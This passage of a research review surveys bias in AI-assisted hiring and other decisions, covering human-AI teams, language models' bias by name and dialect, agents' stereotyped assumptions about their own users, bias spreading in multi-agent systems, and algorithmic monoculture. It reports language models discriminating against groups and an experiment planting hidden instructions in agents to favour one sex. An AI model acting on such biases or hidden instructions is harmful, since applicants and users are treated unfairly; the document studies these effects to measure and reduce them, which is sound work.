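Models can also affect joint decisions in ways that their accuracy does not predict. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment in which online workers saw eight short professional biographies and were asked to find the four that belonged to a given occupation. The other four came from an occupation easily confused with it, such as physician for surgeon. Men and women were equally represented. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler "bag-of-words" model based on which words a text contains, or a random picker. The resulting dataset, Hybrid Hiring, contains 38,400 individual judgements.

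Bias here means a gap between the share of qualified women and the share of qualified men whom people correctly identified. People working alone had a gap of 9 percentage points in favour of women for paralegals and 10 for teachers. With the neural network's advice, these gaps shrank to 3 and 2 points, and no occupation had a significant gap. With the bag-of-words model's advice, the paralegal gap grew to 15 points. For surgeons, people working alone had no significant gap, but with this model's advice they favoured men by 16 points, the same as the model on its own.

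People who saw random recommendations for surgeons also favoured men, by 13 points, so the simpler model may not have caused the whole gap. But when the simpler model was wrong about surgeons, people agreed with it 81% of the time, compared with 65% for the neural network. Peng and colleagues suggest this was because its choices were easier to understand, but this is a guess, as participants saw only the recommendations and the screen looked the same in every condition.

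Both models are much simpler than today's language models, so the directions of these effects are weak evidence about current products. The method of testing the person and the model together is still useful. An employer who had checked only accuracy would have preferred pairing a person with the bag-of-words model, because that combination found more of the right candidates in all six occupations.

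### When people and AI do better together

The field experiment on AI-led interviews for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines is the best evidence that adding AI can improve a process in which people make the decisions. According to Zhao and Wei, the firm randomised 67,056 eligible applications, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 that it assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel report offer rates of 8.70% after human interviews and 9.73% after AI interviews. With AI, the share who started the job was 18% higher and the share who stayed at least a month was 17% higher.

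Applicants also reported less discrimination. In a survey, 5.98% of those whom a human had interviewed felt that the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI. The difference is statistically significant but rests on only 84 such reports, 22 from the human group and 62 from the much larger AI group. More importantly, an applicant sees even less than a reviewer does, namely one interview. A person can feel fairly treated by a process that selects their group at a lower rate, or unfairly treated by one that doesn't. The result is encouraging about how the interviews felt, but it is not a measurement of bias in the offers. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the partner firm after the study ended.)

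The division of labour in this experiment probably matters. Recruiters scored the interviews themselves, with no AI verdict to defer to, and could compare the transcript with the results of a standardised test. When an AI had conducted the interview, they gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test.

Recruiters can also correct an AI that does recommend people. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there could check a list of AI recommendations before searching the CV database, or skip the list. Contacting the AI's top candidates automatically would have given women an impact ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list reached 0.81, and those who checked it and then searched for themselves reached 0.85.

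The recruiters chose how to handle each vacancy, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the vacancies themselves. A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top candidates, 0.79 for the people recruiters chose from the list, and 0.88 for those they found by searching afterwards. These figures do not adjust for qualifications, and none reaches parity. But these recruiters could search beyond the list, which directly remedies an error of omission, and the platform hid names, photographs and gender from them.

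A reviewer can see some biases in a single file. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers who screened allegations of child maltreatment reduced the racial disparities in an algorithm's risk scores. One worker thought it irrelevant that somebody had been in prison ten years before. A reviewer can discount a factor like that case by case, without knowing any group's rate, because she can see that it is there and that it shouldn't count.

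### Conditions for a useful review

Reviewers need time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found in an experiment with medical professionals that time pressure strengthened the influence of AI advice on pathology judgements. Experience and confidence weakened it, although the paper warns that experienced people may also ignore accurate advice. At Jobindex, the ratio rose from 0.73 among the CVs that recruiters viewed to 0.78 among those they opened and 0.85 among the people they contacted. This fits the idea that closer attention helps but does not prove it, since glancing at a CV differs in many other ways from deciding to contact someone.

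It also helps to form a judgement before seeing the machine's, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The order is not always decisive, however. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. They did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either case.

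An independent first judgement also helps to detect bias, because it leaves a record to compare with the final decision. A company with the figures that Wilson and colleagues found for well-paid jobs would have seen a white majority in 49% of choices before the advice and 90% after it. But an employer who has somebody judge every application first has delegated very little, so in practice this would have to be done for a random sample, which should include people the agent rejected.

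Reviewers also need authority to overrule the agent, but on its own that authority can make decisions worse. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 students predicted other people's results in a mathematics test. Letting a human monitor a statistical model made participants more willing to use it but made the decisions less accurate. The professionals in the European study asked for clearer guidance on when to override. In interviews, they also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a reviewer who has the power to reject a biased recommendation may see no reason to do so.

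Finally, someone has to see the totals, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend in calling for regular monitoring of AI-assisted decisions. The form of the totals also matters. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judging discrimination overlook figures they could infer but do not see, and expect equal numbers of each group in whatever list they are given. If an agent invited 80 men and 45 women and rejected 320 men and 255 women, a manager who saw only the invitations might suspect bias against women, while one who saw only the rejections might suspect bias against men. Showing both managers the selection rates, 20% for men and 15% for women, would avoid the problem.

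## How a person's group affects a language model's decisions

A manager can see from selection rates that an agent invites fewer women than men, but not why. The employer probably never asked the agent to consider sex, and may have removed names from the files. A language model can still respond to a person's group, because it learns associations with groups during training and ordinary text contains many clues about who wrote it.

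### How group information reaches a decision

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the internet. In this stage, called pretraining, the model can improve its predictions by learning regularities in the text, including both facts about who holds a job and prejudices about who is good at it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looked inside models for the effects of this training and identified a pattern of internal activity that represents how expert a person is. Altering this pattern changed the models' hiring decisions. Internal signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups even where the decisions did not directly show a difference.

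An association can affect a decision only if the model has some clue to the person's group. A name is the most obvious clue, but an address, a women's college or a turn of phrase can also be one. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) deleted names, pronouns, titles, addresses and colleges from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Each application included a CV and the transcript of a video interview. A simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and sex quite accurately. The remaining clues may include an earlier job that mostly women do, or a recognisable dialect in the interview.

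After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, which usually includes discouraging prejudiced ones. This post-training can reduce a bias, but it can also hide it or overcorrect, so that decisions favour the group developers wanted to protect.

An agent that works for a person, for example by booking travel, also has to estimate what that person wants. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that such agents cannot observe true preferences, so they infer them from prompts, past behaviour and any demographic information they have. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), everyday conversations with language models routinely contain personal details that, combined, may reveal things users don't expect.

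### Stated race and dialect

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of many kinds of decision at once. The researchers, all at Anthropic, had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about a person, on topics including loans, job offers, parole, public housing and organ transplants. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. The researchers filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 questions, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes" to each.

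They compared each group with a 60-year-old white man. If $p$ is the probability of a "yes" for somebody in the group and $p_0$ is the probability for the white man, the discrimination score is essentially the average over all questions of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A score of zero means no difference. If the white man's chance is 50%, a score of +1 means the other person's chance is 73%.

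Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. When race and gender were implied by names instead of stated, the advantages were much smaller, and the advantage for Black people was not statistically significant. Tamkin and colleagues greatly reduced the differences in both directions by adding to the prompt that discrimination is illegal, or by asking the model to think about how to avoid discrimination before deciding.

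*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for Black people when dialect was the only cue. The researchers gave 12 models, up to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and never mentioned race in the prompts. They then measured how strongly each model associated the writer with particular adjectives, jobs or verdicts.

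The models associated the African American English texts with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they preferred a conviction for 68.7% of the African American English texts and 62.1% of the standard English ones. When the prompt described the defendant as guilty of first-degree murder, they preferred a death sentence for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English ones. These rates isolate the effect of dialect, but they don't predict what a model would decide from a full case file.

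Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models gave when asked directly about African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the adjectives they linked with the dialect did not change significantly, going from −1.15 to −1.03. The researchers' explanation is that developers know to train against open racism, but that common training datasets contain no examples that would teach equal treatment of dialects. This reconciles the two studies fairly well, since a Black applicant could benefit from stating their race on a form but still be marked down for the dialect in their interview transcript.

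The prejudice persists in later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions less favourably, mostly by small to moderate margins. The margins generally grew when a model saw both versions side by side, and for DeepSeek-V3 they grew by about half on average. An agent that ranks applicants against each other is closer to the side-by-side test.

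Naming the dialect in the side-by-side test widened the gap for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues see a conflict with the earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models are more favourable when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, whereas this test labelled the writing. Post-training may well teach a model to describe a group positively without changing how it rates the dialect that many of the group's members use.

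### Scores for identical CVs

Most hiring tests use names to signal a candidate's group, as earlier experiments with human recruiters did. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT to score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned experience, education and skills at random and chose names to suggest race and sex. The researchers describe the *PNAS Nexus* version of the study, which covers five models, in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men with the same qualifications.

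Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. An audit of race alone would have missed most of these differences. With equal numbers in the four groups, the gain for Black women and the loss for Black men nearly cancel out, and Black applicants score only about 0.07 points below white applicants overall.

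Score differences of a fraction of a point matter near a cut-off. Suppose an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, which about 35% of applicants do. Compared with a white man, a Black man is then 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance, and a Black woman is 1.7 percentage points more likely.

By contrast, Gaebler and colleagues found that language models generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian job applicants above white ones. The models also rated women moderately higher than men. The researchers made eight versions of each of 801 teaching applications, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and asked eight models to rate them from 1 to 5. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

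Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the business school where one of the researchers works, describes an audit of 11 models that found the same result, with differences that were often just a few percentage points. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the researchers say the cause is unclear, but they suspect post-training that developers intended to correct bias.

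Both teams tested a version of GPT-3.5, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain why one found a penalty for Black men and the other an advantage for Black applicants. The job, the documents and the rating scale all differed between the studies. Gaebler and colleagues also averaged the results for men and women within each race, which could hide a penalty for Black men.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found a strong preference in the other direction. Their simulated screening favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests, and Black men did especially badly. They treated screening as a search problem rather than asking a chatbot for a verdict. In this approach, a model converts the job description and each CV into lists of numbers, then ranks the CVs by how similar their lists are to the job description's. Training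 a chatbot to avoid prejudiced answers may do little to reduce bias in a model that only measures similarity. If the agent in the payroll search retrieved candidates with one kind of model and assessed them with another, the two steps could favour different groups.

### Choosing between two people

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), written for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, repeatedly asked 20 models to choose between two people. The choice benefited the person chosen in 12 scenarios, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a tenancy, and harmed them in another 12, such as a layoff, an eviction or a deportation. Each pair of documents about the two people appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped the second time, so neither sex could benefit from having the better documents.

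The models chose women in 56.4% of the favourable decisions, though the two medical scenarios showed no significant difference. In the unfavourable decisions, they chose men 51.3% of the time, and almost no individual model showed a significant gap. If the models generally preferred women, they should have chosen men for layoffs and evictions by a similar margin, so the results need a more specific explanation.

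Rozado describes the effect in the favourable decisions as small. However, each pair contained one man and one woman, so the percentages are also selection rates, 43.6% for men and 56.4% for women. The impact ratio for men is therefore 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold.

When Rozado removed the line stating each person's gender but kept the names, the models still chose women 54.1% of the time, and the impact ratio for men rose to 0.85. The models chose white candidates very slightly less often in favourable decisions, but this difference disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity line. Rozado recommends masking demographic details, including names where feasible, and continuing to monitor the results for each group.

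Masking may help less with real applications. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from theirs, the ratios between groups barely changed. Rozado's documents came from language models, and the experiment assigned the gender labels independently of their content, so the rest of each document gave away little about the person's group. A real file contains many more clues. (The ratios may also have stayed the same because the groups of real applicants differed in their qualifications.)

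The order of the two candidates mattered about as much as gender. The models picked the first-listed person in 57.2% of the favourable decisions. *Fragile preferences* found a much stronger effect in some models. GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8% of the time but chose the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8% of mixed-sex pairs. If the order is random, this disadvantages individuals by chance but is not a bias against a group. It could become a group bias if an employer sorts applicants by something that correlates with group membership, such as surname. Averaging several runs with the order shuffled, as Rozado suggests, removes most of the problem.

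### Whether newer models reversed the direction

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They created 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level job postings in the US. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model received one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a first telephone interview.

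GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. For comparison, the researchers cite a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction from a field experiment with 108 large US companies.

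None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. Two more favoured Black names weakly, but their gaps were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant gap. Of the 12 newer models with results for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku, and two showed no gap. The table gives the gaps for five of the models in percentage points.

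| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 towards white names | 1.92 towards men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 towards Black names | 2.12 towards women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 towards Black names | 0.18 towards women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 towards Black names | None (0.03) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None (0.14) | None (0.11) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that models first reproduced the bias in their pretraining text, that post-training then overcorrected for it, and that better techniques have since brought some models back towards neutrality. OpenAI's three closed models fit this account. The first favoured white names by 2.12 points, the second favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and the third showed no significant gap.

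The study is much weaker as a history of language models in general, because its "before" is a single model. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured women and non-white people in the tests by Tamkin and colleagues. Versions of GPT-3.5 favoured women in both of the CV-scoring experiments, although the version Gao and colleagues used favoured men. The study also has no direct evidence about how developers trained any of the models. Age can't be the only factor, since one of Meta's Llama models from 2024 had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while a larger Llama model from the same year had no significant gap.

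The wording of a job advert can also affect which candidates a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that inclusive language in an advert could lead models to favour non-white candidates over white ones, while coded language about "cultural fit" could disadvantage them. An employer might therefore reverse a bias by rewriting the advert, without changing the model.

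### Guesses about the person an agent works for

A personal agent can also disadvantage its own user. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI travel agent that books a flight with two stops because of a stereotype about what the user will pay. To look for such assumptions, they took activities from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their days. GPT-5.4 turned these activities into scenarios with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. A language model wrote 20 personas for each race, gender identity or political ideology, and GPT-5.4 then chose an option in the role of each persona.

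The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, in 39.9% of the relevant cases, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas. Only 25% of very conservative personas completed the census online, while all personas in the other ideological groups did. Non-binary personas tended to choose the more private option. In nearly half of the scenarios, all 20 personas in at least one group chose the same option.

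These cases do not show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. They began with 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group, and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference. With four attempts at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone could produce up to about 150 cases. Most of the 506 are probably not due to chance, since two other models ranked the groups in a similar order in over 90% of the 306 retested cases. But those models received the same written personas, so if the text already described a non-binary persona as private, a different model would choose the more private option without sharing the stereotype.

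Deployed agents also work differently, since they may have to infer a user's group and usually know more about the individual. If they made assumptions based on that group, the effects of small choices could add up. Alexander and colleagues describe an agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact. It phones a clinic instead of booking online and texts a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, which leaves the user with fewer records to support a later refund request or complaint.

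The researchers then asked 500 US adults to compare pairs of cases and pick the one that more urgently needed a review for bias. Participants prioritized high-stakes decisions and cases in which every persona in a group made the same choice. The size of the gap affected their priorities only for political ideology. Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority, even when every persona in a group made the same choice.

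Written explanations from 88 participants help show why. People often treated the simulated choices as claims about real groups and judged whether they seemed true. In one scenario, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought a woman would behave that way. When male personas called a child's caregiver more often than female personas did, one participant found the numbers suspicious, saying women are "more attentive to children's needs". Some people found a pattern plausible for sympathetic reasons, such as the idea that non-binary people seek privacy because they face discrimination.

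Participants could therefore overlook a result because it fit a familiar stereotype and flag another because it contradicted one. They were paid online workers who knew that an AI had made the choices and that the differences were statistically significant. A recruiter who sees one file at a time has even less reason to question a decision that matches her expectations.

### Direction and size today

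When a name or label signals a person's group, most of the recent models that researchers have tested favour women over men. The results for race are less consistent, ranging from a penalty for Black men to an advantage for Black applicants in general. Four of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested showed no significant racial gap. In most of the experiments with dialect and document search, the models disadvantaged Black people.

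There is little evidence on how age affects models' decisions. Claude 2.0 disfavoured people over 60, but nine of the ten models in *BiasLab* (2026) slightly favoured older workers. *BiasLab* measured whether models agreed with general statements, such as that organisations benefit more from hiring younger people, and a model that rejects that statement can still choose the younger applicant.

Most of the gaps in favourable decisions are a few percentage points, though forced choices between two people produced a larger gap. Small gaps still matter in a chain of decisions. If 35% of white men reach the 80-point cut-off in the experiment by An and colleagues, about 33.6% of Black men and 36.7% of Black women do. The impact ratio for Black men relative to Black women is 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but three successive steps with the same ratio would give a combined ratio of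 0.77, which does not.

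## Bias from several agents working together and from one model used everywhere

A small bias can grow when one model makes several decisions in a row. It can also change when several agents judge the same applicant together, or when many employers use the same model. Testing one agent on its own can miss these effects.

### How a group of agents changes a bias

Suppose an agent passes 20% of men and 15% of women, an impact ratio of 0.75. The employer replaces it with three such agents, which vote independently, and the majority decides. The majority passes 10.4% of men and 6.1% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.58. If only one of the three has this bias and the others pass 20% of everyone, the ratio is 0.85, which is better than the biased agent's own. In a selective process, voting therefore strengthens a bias that the agents share and dilutes one that only a single agent has. (If the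 agents passed nearly everyone, a vote would narrow the gap instead.)

The effect of discussion is harder to predict, because one agent may correct the others' mistakes or persuade them of its own. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, most of whom work for the payments company Visa, tested discussion in teams of three different language models in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025). Twelve teams predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether each of 763 customers of a German bank was a high credit risk. The models read each other's answers and reasons and revised their own until they agreed or had completed five rounds. In one format they saw the discussion so far, and in the other each first drafted an answer alone.

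The researchers measured bias as the gap between men and women in accuracy and in several kinds of error. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, for three of the teams that predicted income.

| Team | Each model alone | Shared discussion | Separate drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
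| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first team had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can trace a team's bias to its individual agents, so lenders must test the whole system. Across all the teams, the accuracy gap was usually a little smaller than a single model's, with a median reduction of 3% for income and 8% for credit risk. The gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, usually grew slightly. In rare cases it was about ten times as large as a single model's, partly because some single models had very small gaps. Grok 4's precision gap for income was only 0.023, so a team with a gap of 0.23 would be ten times worse than Grok 4 but still better than Claude Sonnet 4, whose gap was 0.277.

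The advice to test the whole system is sound, but the evidence that discussion itself creates bias is weaker. About five changed predictions among the 488 people could raise the first team's gap from 11.5 to 13.6 points. The prompts also told the single models to answer without giving reasons but told the team members to explain their answers, and that difference alone may have changed some answers. A gap in accuracy doesn't show which sex the errors helped, so these figures can't be converted into impact ratios.

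Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, could trace a bias because they had planted it. Their agents predicted whether students would fail a course, and some agents had hidden instructions to favour one sex in borderline cases. The researchers compared predicted failure rates without the instruction ($b$) and with it ($r$), for the favoured group $f$ and the other group $o$:

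$$\text{bias strength} = (b_f - r_f) + (r_o - b_o)$$

If the instruction lowers the favoured group's predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raises the other group's from 30% to 35%, the score is 0.15.

In one arrangement, an agent summarised patterns in the data for a second agent, which made the predictions. When only the summarising agent was instructed to favour women in the mathematics course, the score was 0.228 with Gemini 3 and 0.145 with Qwen 3.6+, but close to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A summary can therefore pass a bias to an agent that has no biased instruction, though not with every model.

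A second arrangement added a conventional statistical predictor. When the predictor and the language model agreed, the system used their answer, and otherwise a judge agent decided. This cut the effect of a biased predicting agent by 74% on average. The protection weakened when the judge and the other agents all had the instruction. With Gemini 3, the score in that case reached 0.366, almost twice the sum of the scores from biasing each agent separately (0.188). Wu and colleagues present this as a general pattern, but in their mathematics results the combined effect exceeded the sum for only two of the five models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4. A planted instruction is also cruder than a prejudice learned in training, so the experiment is better evidence of how bias can spread between agents than of how much spreads in practice.

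### Ten employers and one model

An employer that uses a team of agents can at least see the team's final decisions, but when ten employers use the same model separately, none of them sees what the other nine decided about an applicant.

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting farmland with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can harm employers even if the shared algorithm is the best one available. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two people they hire are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. This happens because a second, independent ranking adds new information,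 whereas a firm that hires second from a shared ranking is relying on the same mistakes as the first.

Applicants are more likely to be rejected everywhere when employers share one judgement. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same judgement, the chance is 1 in 2.

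Now suppose each employer rejects 50% of group A and 55% of group B. If the ten employers judge independently, about 1 in 1,000 people from group A and 2.5 in 1,000 from group B are rejected by all of them. If they share one judgement, those figures rise to 500 and 550. The impact ratio at each employer is 0.9 in both cases, but the gap between the groups in rejections by all ten employers grows from fewer than 2 people per 1,000 to 50.

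Real markets lie somewhere between these extremes. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites a figure that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same CV-screening service, and a lawsuit against the software company Workday concerns screening tools that many employers share. To measure where a market lies, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divide the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means repeated failure is no more common than chance would produce, and the shared judgement in the example scores 512. A high score doesn't prove unfairness, because ten careful hospitals would all reject a surgeon with no medical degree. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found such repeated failures in systems already in use,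 and improving individual models mostly didn't reduce them.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Employers could avoid a monoculture by buying models from different companies, if those models judge differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by comparing 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

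The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, compared with 75% if all the firms shared one ranking. When the firms used a random mix of the 20 models, the figure was about 20%. Using different models helps a great deal, but the firms' judgements are still far from independent. Some agreement between firms is appropriate, since some CVs are a poor fit for the job.

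*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared demographic groups, which Kim and colleagues did not do. It tested ten open models from ten companies. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name to signal race and sex, and the graduation date to signal age. They counted that applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half of the time. If each model independently had a 50% chance of choosing an applicant less than half of the time, about 1% of applicants would be systemically excluded.

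Exclusion affected 5.6% of applicants before the models were post-trained and 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase seems to reflect agreement about qualifications, which influenced the models' choices more after post-training. But exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age. Age made the biggest difference, with average rates of 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. All ten models disfavoured older applicants after post-training, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

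This is the clearest evidence so far that a bias common to many models can lead to unequal repeated rejection. It also adds to the limited evidence on age bias. However, Bone and colleagues changed the graduation date without changing the rest of the profile, so an older applicant could look like someone who had taken longer to achieve the same things. The models were also fairly small and were given lists of skills and job titles instead of full CVs.

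### Why a shared model may do less harm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that examples like the one with ten employers ignore the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A person can accept only one offer, so firms that lose their first choice move down the list, and a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another.

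A shared algorithm can still change who the ten are. Hedden and Raghavan argue that it could make the exclusion of a whole group more or less likely. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out, while a mixture might not shut out any. If no algorithm has such an extreme bias, a shared one cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture could by chance. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

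Their argument is convincing about the total number of people without jobs. It is less reassuring about bias, because a group can be harmed long before it loses every job. If all the models mildly disfavour older people, older people may be over-represented among the ten under either arrangement. The argument also gives little weight to interviews that don't lead to a job, though applicants may learn from them.

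When Kim and colleagues limited each firm in their simulation to one hire, a shared model had some advantages for applicants. Those who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with the time to apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job when firms shared a model, but increased it sevenfold when firms ranked people at random.

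Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list varied prompts, culturally diverse models and personalised systems among the things that might weaken a monoculture. Gao and Jiang's comparison of two screening procedures gives some support for varying prompts, since it suggests that employers who use the same model with different procedures may reject different people. Kim and colleagues' simulation probably overstates how often real employers would agree, because every firm in it used the same prompt and job description.

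More accurate models mistakenly reject fewer applicants, and in the same simulation firms hired the best people when they used the newest models. But more accurate models also agree more when they are wrong, so the remaining mistakes are more likely to fall on the same applicants. Using more accurate or more varied models does not remove a bias that they all have, such as the age bias in the study by Bone and colleagues.

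### Models that prefer AI-written applications

Applicants use language models too, and different screening models may share a preference for text that a language model wrote. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues found that language models tend to prefer product and academic paper descriptions written by other language models to those written by people. In the later version of the experiment, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

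Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 CVs that people wrote before AI writing tools became common. Models rewrote only the opening summary, then chose between their own version and the original. After adjusting for writing quality, the researchers report a bias of 67% to 82% for most of the larger models. The bias is the difference between two probabilities, so 82% means that the model picked its own version 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote for themselves. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

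It is less clear whether models favour their own writing or AI writing in general. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of other models, but that GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data of Laurito and colleagues and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general appeal of each text would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. Outside hiring, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model may pick its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it to judge. The paper compared how often a model picked its own wrong answer with how often it picked another model's, and found that only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference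 remained statistically significant.

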